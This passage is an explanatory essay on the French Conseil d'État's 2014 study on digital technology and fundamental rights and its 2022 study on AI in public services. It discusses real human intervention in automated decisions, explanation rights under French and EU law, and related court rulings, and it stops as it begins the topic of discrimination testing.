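# The Conseil d'État's 2014 study on digital technology and fundamental rights, and its link to the 2022 study on artificial intelligence

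## The two studies and the case for regulating algorithms

The Conseil d'État is France's highest administrative court and also advises the government on legal matters, including draft laws. It publishes a study each year on a subject it chooses, and others at the Prime Minister's request. Two of these studies deal with programs that sort and assess people. *Le numérique et les droits fondamentaux* ("Digital technology and fundamental rights"), published in September 2014, made 50 proposals and called for a "law of predictive algorithms". Such algorithms use data to estimate a person's future behaviour or risk, as in credit scoring. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, published in August 2022, covers artificial intelligence (AI) in public services.

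The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was still a draft when the Conseil d'État wrote its 2014 study. It has applied since May 2018 and sets the rules under which organisations may process information about identifiable people in the European Union. The EU AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to the risk they pose, was still a draft at the time of the 2022 study. The Union adopted it in 2024.

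Neither study has legal force, so ministers and judges may ignore them. Their influence comes from the standing of the Conseil d'État, whose members examine the government's bills before Parliament sees them and later judge disputes with the administration. The 2014 study depends on other institutions to carry out its 50 proposals, and a line headed *vecteur* ("vehicle") under each one names the instrument to be used. This may be an EU regulation or directive, a French statute, a decree, or action by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. It may also be soft law, meaning recommendations, guidelines and charters that steer conduct without binding force. More than ten of the proposals rely on soft law.

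### How the Conseil d'État made the 2014 study

Jacky Richard and Laurent Cytermann, rapporteurs of the Conseil's section for reports and studies, wrote the 2014 study with help from two junior members, Tristan Aureau and Angélique Delorme. The Conseil d'État held 70 hearings between July 2013 and July 2014. The witnesses included the head of the foreign intelligence service, a founder of the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net, Google France and the data broker Acxiom. The rapporteurs travelled to Brussels twice, and in Paris they heard Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the draft GDPR.

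They also tested their ideas on a "contact group" of about twenty people, which met four times between November 2013 and June 2014. Through it, Microsoft France's legal director and a former head of Google France could comment on the work at every stage, as could the CNIL's secretary general, a consumer association and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights group.

The rapporteurs drafted the 2014 study after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had begun in June 2013. While they were drafting, the Court of Justice of the European Union delivered two major judgments. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (8 April 2014), it struck down the EU rules that made telecoms companies store records of their customers' communications. In *Google Spain* (13 May 2014), it held that people may ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. The study contains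 proposals on both issues.

In 1998 the Conseil d'État had maintained that the internet needed no law of its own, because the ordinary rules on advertising, tax or intellectual property applied there too. By 2014 it thought this position needed heavy qualification, and it gave the law of predictive algorithms as one example. It wanted the law to recognise platforms and algorithms, which the law had so far mostly overlooked.

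The 50 proposals fall into five groups. Three proposals set out principles, including a duty of loyalty for online platforms. Eight would strengthen individuals and associations. The largest group, with twenty, would redesign legal instruments and the role of public authorities, and it includes proposals 23 to 27 on the law of predictive algorithms. Eleven concern the state's own use of data, including police files and intelligence, and the last eight deal with European and international cooperation.

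Much of this design follows from the observation that people accept terms of service without reading them, as several experts at the hearings admitted doing themselves. The Conseil d'État considered this rational, because reading the terms gains a user nothing when the service imposes them on everybody and its competitors offer no better. Existing rights mostly let people stay out of data processing, which almost nobody chooses to do, and give them little say over how their data is used if they take part.

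### Three risks

The study makes its case for regulating algorithms in only a few pages, which open with examples. Google's PageRank orders websites by relevance, and a new version can push a shop's pages down the list and cost the shop a lot of money. Facebook's news feed chooses which friends' posts a user sees partly by how much they have interacted recently, so posts from old friends gradually disappear. Employers used algorithms to preselect applicants and predict which employees would resign, and the French state was preparing to search airline passenger data for risky profiles. The Conseil d'État considered such tools indisputably useful, but it named three sources of risk to people's freedoms.

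The first risk is confinement in personalisation. A service can be personalised by its user, or by its operator using what it knows about the user. Most sites do the latter, so users see what the operator predicts they will like, often without knowing that this is happening. Because algorithms predict future wishes from past behaviour, they also tend to repeat the same suggestions. Amazon, for example, keeps recommending comics to a teenager who likes them, without allowing for a sudden interest in Heidegger. The evidence for this risk is thin. The Conseil offered examples, a remark by the founder of an online-reputation company that the rich see a different internet from the poor, and an imagined cinema in which two spectators at the same screening see different stories, but no measurement of how far personalisation narrows what people read or buy.

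Its second worry was misplaced trust in results that look objective. The Tricot report, an official French report of 1975, had already warned against believing that computers make no mistakes. By 2014 the belief had taken a new form, that decisions will be sound if they apply correlations a machine has found in enough data. The Conseil d'État answered that the data may be biased and that a correlation may not reflect a cause. It argued that algorithms always embody somebody's choices, so the important question is who understands and controls them. Because of complexity and trade secrecy, designers know far more about an algorithm than the people it assesses.

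The Conseil's most original writing is on the third risk, unfairness. Insurers, bankers, recruiters and sellers all want to know as much as possible about the people they deal with. The law limits what they may find out, but for a long time the difficulty of getting information limited them more. Now that data is easy to get, lawmakers face a choice they never had to make before.

Young drivers pay high car insurance premiums because insurers can only judge them by age. Suppose eight young drivers each cost their insurer 400 euros a year and two others each cost 1,900. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge all ten 700 euros to cover its costs, while one that can will charge the eight 400 and the two 1,900. The careful majority gains, which one may well call fairer. But insurers' inability to tell drivers apart had created what the Conseil d'État called "implicit solidarities"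 between good and bad risks, and it asked whether it is right to end them.

The Conseil d'État had a real case to draw on. A ministerial order had provided for reducing the reimbursement of patients with sleep apnoea who did not use their breathing device enough. A sensor in the device reported their use automatically. On 14 February 2014, the Conseil's urgent-applications judge suspended the order because there was serious doubt about its legality. Such a measure might affect the fundamental principles of social security, which only Parliament may settle. The ruling left open whether such a rule would be fair.

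The Conseil generalised the point by borrowing from John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", that is, without knowing their own place in it. On this reading, data protection law limits how far anyone may lift the veil that covers each person's situation. The Conseil uses the idea loosely, since Rawls's veil is a thought experiment in which people don't know their own position, whereas the insurance example concerns a real market in which the company lacks information about its customers. Still, people who did not know whether they would turn out to be good or bad risks might well prefer to share the cost, and an insurer's ignorance makes them share it without anyone having chosen to.

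The Conseil did not settle the question and called for wide debate. It was similarly hesitant in its proposals. Those on human intervention, transparency and testing address the second risk fairly directly. On fairness, however, apart from looking for unlawful discrimination, the Conseil only asked the authorities to study prices based on personal data, with a law to follow. On confinement, it encouraged considering cultural diversity in music and video recommendations, though its proposals on platforms are also relevant.

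### Antoinette Rouvroy's objection

On the second risk, the Conseil relied on Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal scholar at the University of Namur in Belgium. It heard her on 14 April 2014, adopted her warning about "algorithmic governmentality", and printed her fifteen-page essay, *Des données sans personne* ("Data without anyone"), among the contributions at the end of the volume. Rouvroy uses the term to mean government through statistical profiles, which allows those who govern to act without looking for causes or encountering the person.

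Her argument starts with how profiles are made. A program looks for patterns in the data of very many people, and for this purpose one person's data are interchangeable with another's. A few trivial facts are then enough to match somebody to a pattern. She cites call centres that selected applicants by traits with no causal link to the job, such as belonging to two social networks rather than one or three. Although nobody fits a profile completely and no profile is aimed at an identified person, profiles change the opportunities open to the people who match them.

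Rouvroy then challenges the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's defence of data mining. He argued that algorithms spread scrutiny over everybody, whereas human officers concentrate it on minorities, and that the public's dislike of data mining may reflect a majority's wish to keep the burden on others. She accepts that data mining can look impartial, but denies that this makes it just. For example, an insurer might infer from patterns in data that victims of domestic violence are bad risks and refuse them life insurance. The refusal could be statistically sound and economically rational, but it would be socially unjust. Even if profiles fitted people perfectly, she argues, human assessment would still be necessary, because justice in law depends on people being able to contest its results.

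Although this part of the essay supports the Conseil d'État, another part undermines it. Rouvroy describes a "fetishism" of personal data, in which the law protects information about identified individuals while power has moved to impersonal categories built from everyone's traces. The Conseil kept personal data at the centre of its approach. Its first proposal would treat data protection as a right to "informational self-determination", under which individuals decide how others use their data. Its twelfth would let organisations reuse personal data for statistics as long as they guarantee anonymity. If Rouvroy is right, the twelfth proposal allows the statistical processing that creates profiles.

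Her essay overstates one part of the case by placing metadata, the records of who communicated when and from where, entirely outside data protection law. The 1995 EU directive already covered any information relating to an identifiable person, which plainly includes call records tied to a subscriber. Her argument about profiles does not depend on that claim, because it concerns what an organisation can infer about one person from other people's data. The study contains no reply to the argument about profiles.

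### What the study made of AI

The Conseil d'État's 2014 study discusses AI in only a few pages on connected objects, and none of its 50 proposals mentions AI by name. It gives Apple's voice assistant Siri and the Nest thermostat, which learns its owner's habits, as existing examples. It also mentions programs that suggest a medical diagnosis, and a French government forecast of autonomous "intelligent objects" from 2020. The Conseil d'État saw open questions about liability for intelligent robots and limits on what they may do, and thought that an ethics for relations between people and such machines still largely had to be developed.

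The Conseil's more lasting remark, in the passage on trust, is that progress in machine learning might make it hard for designers themselves to understand all the workings of their systems. A footnote defines machine learning as a mechanism by which algorithms improve on their own, by learning from the gap between their predictions and reality. Even as a possibility, this difficulty affects the remedy, because a duty to explain an algorithm assumes that someone is able to explain it.

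### Reception

Algorithms were a small part of the Conseil d'État's public presentation of its 2014 study, *Le numérique et les droits fondamentaux*. The press kit for the 9 September press conference gives them one page among sixteen questions and answers.

A month later, on 8 October, Jean-Marc Sauvé, the Conseil's vice-president and in practice its head, presented the study to the law committee of the National Assembly. According to the minutes of the session, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 3* (2014), Sauvé listed rules for algorithms and profiling among the tasks of public authorities at European level. Richard stated the principle that predictive algorithms must always leave a share to human intervention. Maryvonne de Saint-Pulgent, who presided over the section for reports and studies, made the distinction on which the whole scheme depends, and which Rouvroy's essay questions.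 She said that statistical uses of data, which do not concern particular people, should stay very free, while uses that target people, such as rating a borrower or looking for likely fraudsters, should remain under France's data protection act of 1978.

The welcome was warm. The committee's chairman, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, whom the Conseil had consulted during its work, noted that the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, had judged the study positively. Another deputy called it a mine for lawmakers. The reservations in the Assemblée nationale minutes are specific:

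- Laurence Dumont pointed out that many proposals came down to soft law or waited on an EU regulation at least two years away. She doubted that new missions for the CNIL would achieve much without more money.
- Luc Belot regretted that debate on these subjects was so often defensive in tone.
- Sandrine Mazetier feared that self-determination would leave individuals alone against large companies, and asked about a form of property right in Europeans' data that the EU would defend for them.
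- Olivier Marleix contrasted the care that French lawmakers took to restrain the state's use of fingerprints with how little they could find out about Apple's.

Thirteen deputies spoke, including Urvoas. They asked about data ownership, search engines, surveillance and the blocking of websites, but none asked about algorithms. Dumont's point about timing applies most strongly to the algorithm proposals, because the first of them was to be implemented through the same unfinished regulation, together with soft law.

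### The 2022 study

The Prime Minister requested the second study, and the Conseil's plenary general assembly adopted it on 31 March 2022. It is narrower than the 2014 study in that it covers only the public sector (the state, local authorities and public establishments), but wider in that it covers every use of AI there, from road maintenance and the targeting of tax audits to military image analysis. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* also defines AI broadly, following the draft AI Act of the time in including both systems that learn from examples and older "expert systems" whose rules people write by hand.

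The Conseil had noticed that there was little literature on AI in public services and that nobody had compiled a list of uses. It therefore sent administrations a questionnaire, held hearings and drew up its own map of uses, which fills about eighty pages of annex. It found that deployment was slow, uneven and often experimental. Fully automated decisions were rare, and most systems helped an official to decide or took over a side task such as translation.

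The Conseil concluded from this that France should move faster. In one chapter heading it called for accelerating the deployment of public AI systems, and in the summary it urged the country to create the moment instead of waiting for it. The benefits it expected included quicker handling of applications, services available around the clock, and more staff time for hard cases. Writing eight months before the release of ChatGPT, the Conseil called fears of machines enslaving people, or of mass surveillance, largely exaggerated, and described general AI, able to do all the tasks normally left to humans, as science fiction.

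*Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, the 2022 study, presents safeguards as conditions for the success of public AI. It sets out seven principles for trustworthy systems: human primacy, performance, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency, security, environmental sustainability and strategic autonomy. Its summary describes doubtful public acceptance as a serious obstacle to deployment and trust as the way to overcome it. This reasoning is open to objection because it can make protecting people look like a means to faster adoption. In 2014, the Conseil had started from rights and asked how technology affected them. The difference arises partly because the Prime Minister commissioned the 2022 study to examine how the state could use AI. However, the principle of human primacy also limits that use, since it requires that a system's interference with fundamental rights not be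 disproportionate to its expected benefits. A system that fails this test should not enter service, even if it would speed up the work.

The summary of the 2022 study returns to several warnings from 2014. Under human primacy, the Conseil warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to endorse what a machine proposes. Under transparency, it says that the reasoning of deep learning systems is difficult to reconstruct, which in 2014 it had described only as a possibility. It also asks designers to choose openly between competing ideas of fairness and warns that training data may hide biases.

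This overlap is weak evidence of direct borrowing, because by 2022 these ideas had appeared in many other sources. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already mentioned automation bias. An EU expert group's 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI" also set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination. In France, the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani reported on AI in 2018, just before the government launched the national strategy that the 2022 study presents itself as following.

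One indirect link to the 2014 study is easier to trace. In proposal 11, the Conseil d'État proposed a permanent mission to lead public debate on the ethics of digital technology, to be assigned either to the CNIL by law or to the government's digital advisory council by decree. Parliament gave the CNIL a similar task in 2016. The CNIL began with a public debate on algorithms and reported on it in December 2017.

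## Real human intervention in automated decisions

France has restricted automated decisions about people since its data protection act of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of the original act barred public and private decisions that involved assessing human behaviour from resting solely on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. By 2014 the rule was in article 10 and applied to decisions with legal effects. Neither version specified how much a person has to do before a decision no longer rests "solely" on automated processing.

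The CNIL met this problem in 1981 with GAMIN (*gestion automatisée de médecine infantile*), a system for processing the compulsory health certificates that doctors fill in during pregnancy and a child's first year. GAMIN used 170 data items and a model of medical and social risk factors to pick out children "at risk" for closer monitoring by the mother-and-child health services. The CNIL accepted that the system did not directly breach article 2, because the profile only helped staff to classify a child. It still refused to authorise GAMIN because the model contained uncertainties that a doctor's later case-by-case check might not correct, and because too much trust in it would lead the services to neglect children outside the selection, some of whom needed help.

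In its 2014 study, the Conseil d'État concluded from GAMIN that the appearance of human intervention is not enough. It reasoned that a supposed decision aid is really a decision system if people adopt its proposals in 99% of cases. That figure is hypothetical, and the CNIL did not rely on any such rate in its 1981 reasoning. GAMIN also had a defect that such a rate cannot reveal, because a doctor could examine every selected child carefully and often overrule the model without ever seeing a child it had missed.

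### Proposal 23

In proposal 23, the Conseil d'État asked the authorities to confirm that human intervention must be real and not just formal, and to publish criteria for judging it. It suggested considering the decision-maker's skills and qualifications, and how much discretion the organisation's procedures allow. The decision-maker should also have enough information to justify departing from the algorithm's proposal. A loan officer who sees only a score lacks that information, however experienced she is. The organisation could also keep statistics on its follow rate, the share of the algorithm's proposals that its staff adopt, which the Conseil called a good indicator of whether the intervention is effective.

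The 2014 study recommended that the EU regulation then under negotiation state the principle that human intervention must be real. The criteria for judging this would go in soft law, either a CNIL recommendation or an opinion of the G29, the group of European data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board replaced the G29 in 2018. This division made some sense because the ban on fully automated decisions was already binding. The criteria would only explain how to apply it, and the CNIL could have issued them before the regulation was adopted. The information a human reviewer needs also differs between a hospital and a bank. But an organisation that ignores a recommendation risks little unless a regulator or a judge interprets the ban in the same way.

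The European Parliament had gone further in the draft regulation it adopted on 12 March 2014, which the Conseil cited in support. The draft ruled out profiling measures with significant effects if they rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. "Predominantly" would have covered many decision aids that staff nearly always follow. The final GDPR has only "solely", so whether such a decision is covered still depends on what the human really does.

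On 28 October 2014 Philippe Le Ray, an opposition deputy, asked the government how it would act on this recommendation. The government replied on 13 December 2016, in a text printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 67500*. It welcomed most of the study's proposals, but on this one it said that its Digital Republic Act relied on transparency. Administrations would, under certain conditions, publish the rules of their main algorithms, tell people when an algorithm had contributed to a decision about them, and explain the rules on request. The government set no criteria for human intervention. Transparency is a different remedy, because people can know that an algorithm was used, and even know its rules, without knowing whether the official who signed the decision had read the file.

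### What a follow rate can show

The 99% argument has a flaw, although it is intuitive. Suppose a system makes proposals on 1,000 applications and 980 of the proposals are correct. The table compares four imaginary teams of reviewers.

| What the reviewers do | Wrong proposals they correct (out of 20) | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|
| Check every file and catch every error | 20 | 98% |
| Check the files but miss half the errors | 10 | 99% |
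| Approve everything unread | 0 | 100% |
| Reject 20 proposals at random | 0.4 on average | 98% |

The best team of reviewers and a team that rejects decisions at random can follow the system equally often. A team that catches half of the system's errors follows it 99% of the time, the rate that the Conseil d'État treated as proof of a sham. When the system is good, the follow rate alone therefore cannot show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping its decisions, and they could easily meet a target rate by overruling it now and then for no reason.

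*Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, the Conseil's 2022 study, still treats the approval rate as one of the main clues to whether human intervention is real. It considers a rate near 100% grounds for suspicion and cites proposal 23 of the 2014 study in a footnote. But it adds that the rate is not enough on its own, because officials would logically follow an extremely good system very often. In that case, an occasional refusal may be a sign that somebody is watching for the worst errors.

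The rate is more useful once the organisation knows how accurate the system is. If the system is right only 90% of the time and reviewers follow 99% of its proposals, then out of 1,000 files they adopt 990 proposals, of which at most 900 can be correct. At least 9% of all their decisions are therefore errors they let through. To estimate accuracy, the organisation could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of files without seeing the system's proposals. For a system like GAMIN, that sample has to include people the system did not select. The organisation could test reviewers more directly by planting some wrong proposals among the real ones and counting how many they catch before any decision goes out. Logs of the time spent on each file are easier to collect but are weaker evidence, because an official can keep a file open without thinking about it.

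### Article 22 and the G29 guidelines

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards.

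Article 22 does not define real intervention. The G29 did so in its guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018, and came close to proposal 23. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These conditions largely match the Conseil d'État's three criteria, and they appeared in one of the two instruments it had suggested. The G29 also asked organisations to record the degree and stage of human involvement when they assess a system's risks, but not how often reviewers follow the system's output.

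In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the same decision. The change would let companies automate more decisions without altering what counts as human intervention.

### France opens the door to full automation

While the G29 was tightening the meaning of "solely", France was relaxing the ban for its own administration. A 2018 law allows public bodies to make individual decisions entirely by algorithm. The government argued that some decisions, such as the calculation of income tax, need no human intervention to protect people's rights. The Défenseur des droits lists the conditions for such decisions in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024). The administration must inform the person, keep control of the processing and have a human handle any administrative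 appeal. It may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

Opponents of the law challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes. They argued that with self-learning algorithms the administration would not know the rules behind its own decisions. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the provision because the algorithm may only apply rules and criteria that the administration has defined in advance. An algorithm that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of a decision unless the administration controls and validates it. This seems to leave room for machine learning if officials train a model, examine it and freeze it before use. It is less clear what validation would mean for a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct.

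The 2018 law also changed the role of proposal 23's test for real human intervention. In 2014 the test was meant to enforce a ban on fully automated decisions. In French administration it now mostly determines which safeguards apply, and it gives public bodies a motive to present a rubber stamp as a human decision. For example, an office that uses health data to award disability benefits may use an algorithm only if an official takes part in the decision.

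### The SCHUFA judgment

The closest parallel to the 99% argument in European case law concerns credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments and passes this score to banks. If only the bank "decides", the score is only preparation for the decision, and article 22 does not apply to SCHUFA. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether this interpretation was correct.

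In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the three-way arrangement between agency, bank and customer would otherwise leave a gap in legal protection. It noted that a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", in a passage that Law360 quotes in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

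Like the Conseil d'État in 2014, the Court considered what happens in practice rather than the formal division of tasks, but it placed the decision earlier in the process. On the Conseil's reasoning, the bank pretends to decide, whereas under the judgment the agency that produces the score is directly subject to article 22. The Court's phrase is also narrower than the overall rate at which a bank follows the scores, because it concerns only poor scores. A bank may well reject many applicants with good scores for other reasons, which would lower the overall rate without helping applicants with poor scores.

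The judgment gives no threshold for "strongly". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, explains that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. In the next dispute, somebody will have to prove how lenders or officials behave, and the statistics that the Conseil wanted organisations to keep would be obvious evidence. The Défenseur des droits has already raised the question for France's family benefit funds, which use risk scores to help decide which recipients to check for errors and fraud.

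### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses human intervention through system design. It covers only high-risk systems, which include many used to assess entitlement to benefits or allocate places in education, and it applies whether or not a human formally takes the decision. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

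Much of proposal 23 is therefore binding law for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule the system, but it sets no test of whether they do so when they should. Providers can also take some systems out of the high-risk category, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never systems that profile people. The Défenseur des droits worries that public bodies will use this route to avoid the safeguards.

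The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and education.

### Human primacy in the 2022 study

The Conseil d'État returned to the subject in its 2022 study, *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, when it set out its principle of human primacy. It mainly added two psychological risks, automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias can turn a decision aid into a decision system without anyone intending it, because officials may come to think they need no other information. Anchoring can have the same effect, because an official who sees the machine's answer first has difficulty moving away from it. These risks weaken the 2014 criteria, since an official may have the skills, the authority and a full file and still defer to the machine's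 answer.

The Conseil therefore asked for an overall analysis of how people reach the decision. It would treat a decision as automated if the official lacks the time or skills to form an independent view, or if a study of their decisions shows that they consider only the machine's recommendation. The criteria in proposal 23 did not include time, which is probably the easiest of these conditions to check. In the extreme case, an official signs thousands of decisions without ever being in a position to refuse one. The Conseil called such a signature a screen for complete abdication to the system.

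In 2022, the Conseil d'État was also less confident than in 2014 that human intervention improves decisions. On some tasks, such as detecting disease in medical images, people may be less reliable than the machine, and their presence may give the public false reassurance. The Conseil also held that the administration may choose whether to let individual officials depart from the system's result. Despite looking like a retreat, this position is compatible with the room for manoeuvre in proposal 23 of the 2014 study if an administration that denies its officials this discretion admits that its decisions are automated.

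The Conseil suggested that software warn officials who are about to override its result, let them continue, and log the override. It also suggested training staff to recognise when to distrust a result. For sensitive systems, it favoured review by a group, and gave the example of a French dental health association that was testing a "human guarantee" panel for an image-recognition tool. Patients, health institutions and the tool's designer sit on the panel, and independent dentists advise it. The panel meets every three months to check results, some chosen at random and others because of reported problems.

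### What the Défenseur des droits found

The best French evidence on human intervention in practice comes from education. Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, sends applications to each institution, and many institutions rank them with a local algorithm. The Constitutional Council has ruled that these decisions may not rest exclusively on an algorithm and that a committee, then the head of the institution, must assess each application on its merits. The Défenseur des droits notes that the law degree at the university Paris I alone received 14,777 applications in 2018, and that committees have about a month to review them. That is nearly 500 files a day, including weekends. It is hard to believe that every file was assessed individually at that rate, though the figures do not show how many went unread.

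A complaint about Affelnet, which assigns pupils to *lycées* (upper secondary schools), gives more direct proof. In 2021 the system rejected all of one girl's choices. Her parents, surprised because her marks were good, asked for the data behind the decision and found that her school results were recorded as 0.000. The education authority said that such a value could reflect an exemption or an absence, but nobody had checked. The authority gave the ombudsman's staff no evidence that the committee responsible had looked at the case, and the staff concluded that the decision had been entirely automated. Almost any human reading would have caught the error, so the case tested human review in the same way as a deliberately planted error, though by accident.

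It is still a single case. The Défenseur des droits suspects that Affelnet decisions may be automated on a large scale, but acknowledges that there are few complaints about algorithms. People contest the outcome and rarely see the process, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that there are few problems. The ombudsman also cites legal scholar Winston Maxwell's point that officials who depart from the algorithm often have to justify themselves to a superior, while those who follow it do not. Under such a rule, officials will follow the algorithm more often over time, even if they are competent and have enough time.

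Ten years after the 2014 study, the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, wrote that the study's recommendation on criteria was still struggling to take shape. This is a little harsh, since the G29 had published general criteria and the ombudsman's own account draws on them. But France lacked criteria specific enough for an admissions committee to apply or be judged against. The ombudsman therefore asked for compulsory criteria and procedures, with the human's tasks defined in advance, and referred to proposals for testing whether the intervention works.

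If that proves impossible, the Défenseur des droits suggests no longer examining human behaviour and instead adopting a test devised by the legal scholar Liane Huttner. A decision would count as automated whenever the algorithm's result is clear, precise and complete enough to serve alone as the decision. This would be much easier to verify than an official's reasoning, but it would put careful reviewers under the same rules as careless ones. Since fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, services that handle disability or illness might have to give up tools whose results their staff do check properly.

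## Explaining decisions and testing algorithms for discrimination

A reviewer needs a reason to depart from an algorithm's proposal, and often only the person concerned can supply it. In the Affelnet case, the parents discovered the zeros in their daughter's file only after the system had rejected all her choices. Proposal 24 of the 2014 study would have given them the data beforehand.

### Proposal 24

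The Conseil d'État wanted anyone who takes a decision with the help of an algorithm to disclose the personal data the algorithm used and explain its general reasoning. The person affected could then comment to the human responsible before the decision was made. This proposal was modelled on adversarial procedure, in which each side may answer the other's case. The study cited Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who had argued in 2013 for "due process" in decisions based on big data. The Conseil d'État wanted these duties set out in a French statute or an EU regulation rather than in soft law.

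In the study's example, a lender would tell an applicant that it uses a certain piece of information because studies have found that it correlates with default. Suppose the program marks an applicant down for a missed payment and a recent change of job. Once she sees the data, she can show that the missed payment was somebody else's. She cannot refute the correlation between changing jobs and defaulting, but she can explain that she left a temporary job for a permanent one, a fact missing from the program's data.

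Knowing the "general reasoning" of an algorithm does not show a loan applicant how much each factor counted in her case, or what would have changed the result. The Conseil also warns elsewhere in the study that a correlation may not reflect a cause, yet the lender only has to report the correlation. An applicant who thinks it spurious would have to prove this without the lender's data.

The most ambitious part of the Conseil's proposal, in footnote 502, was to give people the right to comment whenever an algorithm assisted a decision, even if a human clearly took it. They would not first have to prove that the official had merely signed what the machine proposed. The draft EU regulation, by contrast, made a chance to comment one of the conditions for a decision not to count as solely automated. A similar French rule for contracts, which dated from 2004, had helped the CNIL to authorise automatic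 credit scoring. Under both texts, a company could therefore escape the restriction on automated decisions partly by letting people comment.

### The Digital Republic Act

The deputy Philippe Le Ray, in *Question écrite n° 67501*, also asked the government what it intended to do about proposal 24. In December 2016 the government again cited the Digital Republic Act as in line with the recommendation, but only for relations between the public and the administration. The reply did not mention the right to comment before a decision, or lenders, although the study had used a lender as its example.

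Article 4 of the Act, which contains the duties to inform people and to explain the rules on request, covers any individual decision taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing. An implementing decree of March 2017 lists what the person may obtain:

- the degree and manner in which the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data processed and their sources;
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation;
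- the operations the algorithm carried out.

The first item only makes sense if the rule covers decision aids, so on this point the Act follows footnote 502. The third requires more than proposal 24, because it concerns the person's own case. But the person receives the explanation only after the decision, and only on request. French administrative law lets people comment before many unfavourable decisions, but generally not before decisions on their own applications, such as those for a grant or a university place.

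A decree exempts administrations with fewer than 50 staff from article 6, which requires administrations to publish the rules of their main algorithms. Both articles also allow exceptions for protected secrets, including information whose release would hamper the detection of offences. This exception matters for anti-fraud systems, where people may most want to know why the administration selected them.

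The 2018 law that allowed fully automated administrative decisions also added a right to learn, on request, the rules behind automated decisions made by companies. This right applies only if the decision is solely automated, a limit that footnote 502 was meant to remove.

### Parcoursup

When Parliament created Parcoursup in 2018, it made an exception to the 2016 Act to protect the secrecy of the admissions committees. Rejected candidates could ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision, but the Act's general duties did not otherwise apply to the institutions' local algorithms.

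The students' union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for its algorithm, and a court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to disclose it. In June 2019 the Conseil d'État, sitting as a court, overturned that ruling because the statute reserved this information for candidates. The Conseil's 2014 proposal would not have helped UNEF either, since it gave rights only to the person facing the decision, not to associations or researchers.

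UNEF then challenged the statute before the Constitutional Council. In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the Council recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents and accepted that the secrecy of deliberations could limit it. It upheld the statute on condition that each institution publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it used algorithms. This is less than publishing the algorithm, because a list of criteria without weights would not let an outsider recalculate a ranking. It does let outsiders compare institutions, which a candidate cannot do from information about her own case alone.

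### Explanations in EU law

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because she was not creditworthy enough, according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company would not adequately explain to her how it had reached that result.

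The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant who learns that she would have got the contract with one fewer missed payment knows what to check and what to change, although she learns little about whether the model treats groups fairly. If the company invokes trade secrets, it has to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. National law may not rule out access in advance.

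This right is stronger than proposal 24 in content but narrower in scope. The GDPR guarantees the explanation only for the solely automated decisions covered by article 22, although the *SCHUFA* judgment broadened that category. The European Parliament's draft of March 2014 had required a human assessment that included an explanation of the resulting decision. In the final text, the phrase about explaining the decision remains only in a recital, a part of the preamble that is not binding on its own.

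Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer to footnote 502. It applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" the output of most high-risk systems, whether or not a human is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is listed as a high-risk use, so the study's loan applicant would have this right even if a bank employee had examined her file, but only after the refusal. On the Act's original timetable, article 86 was to apply from August 2026.

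### Proposal 25 and hidden sensitive data

Explaining a decision to the person it affects is a poor way to find discrimination. A refused applicant may receive an accurate explanation of her own score and never learn that people of her origin are refused twice as often. In proposal 25, the Conseil looked to tests of algorithms' results to detect discrimination.

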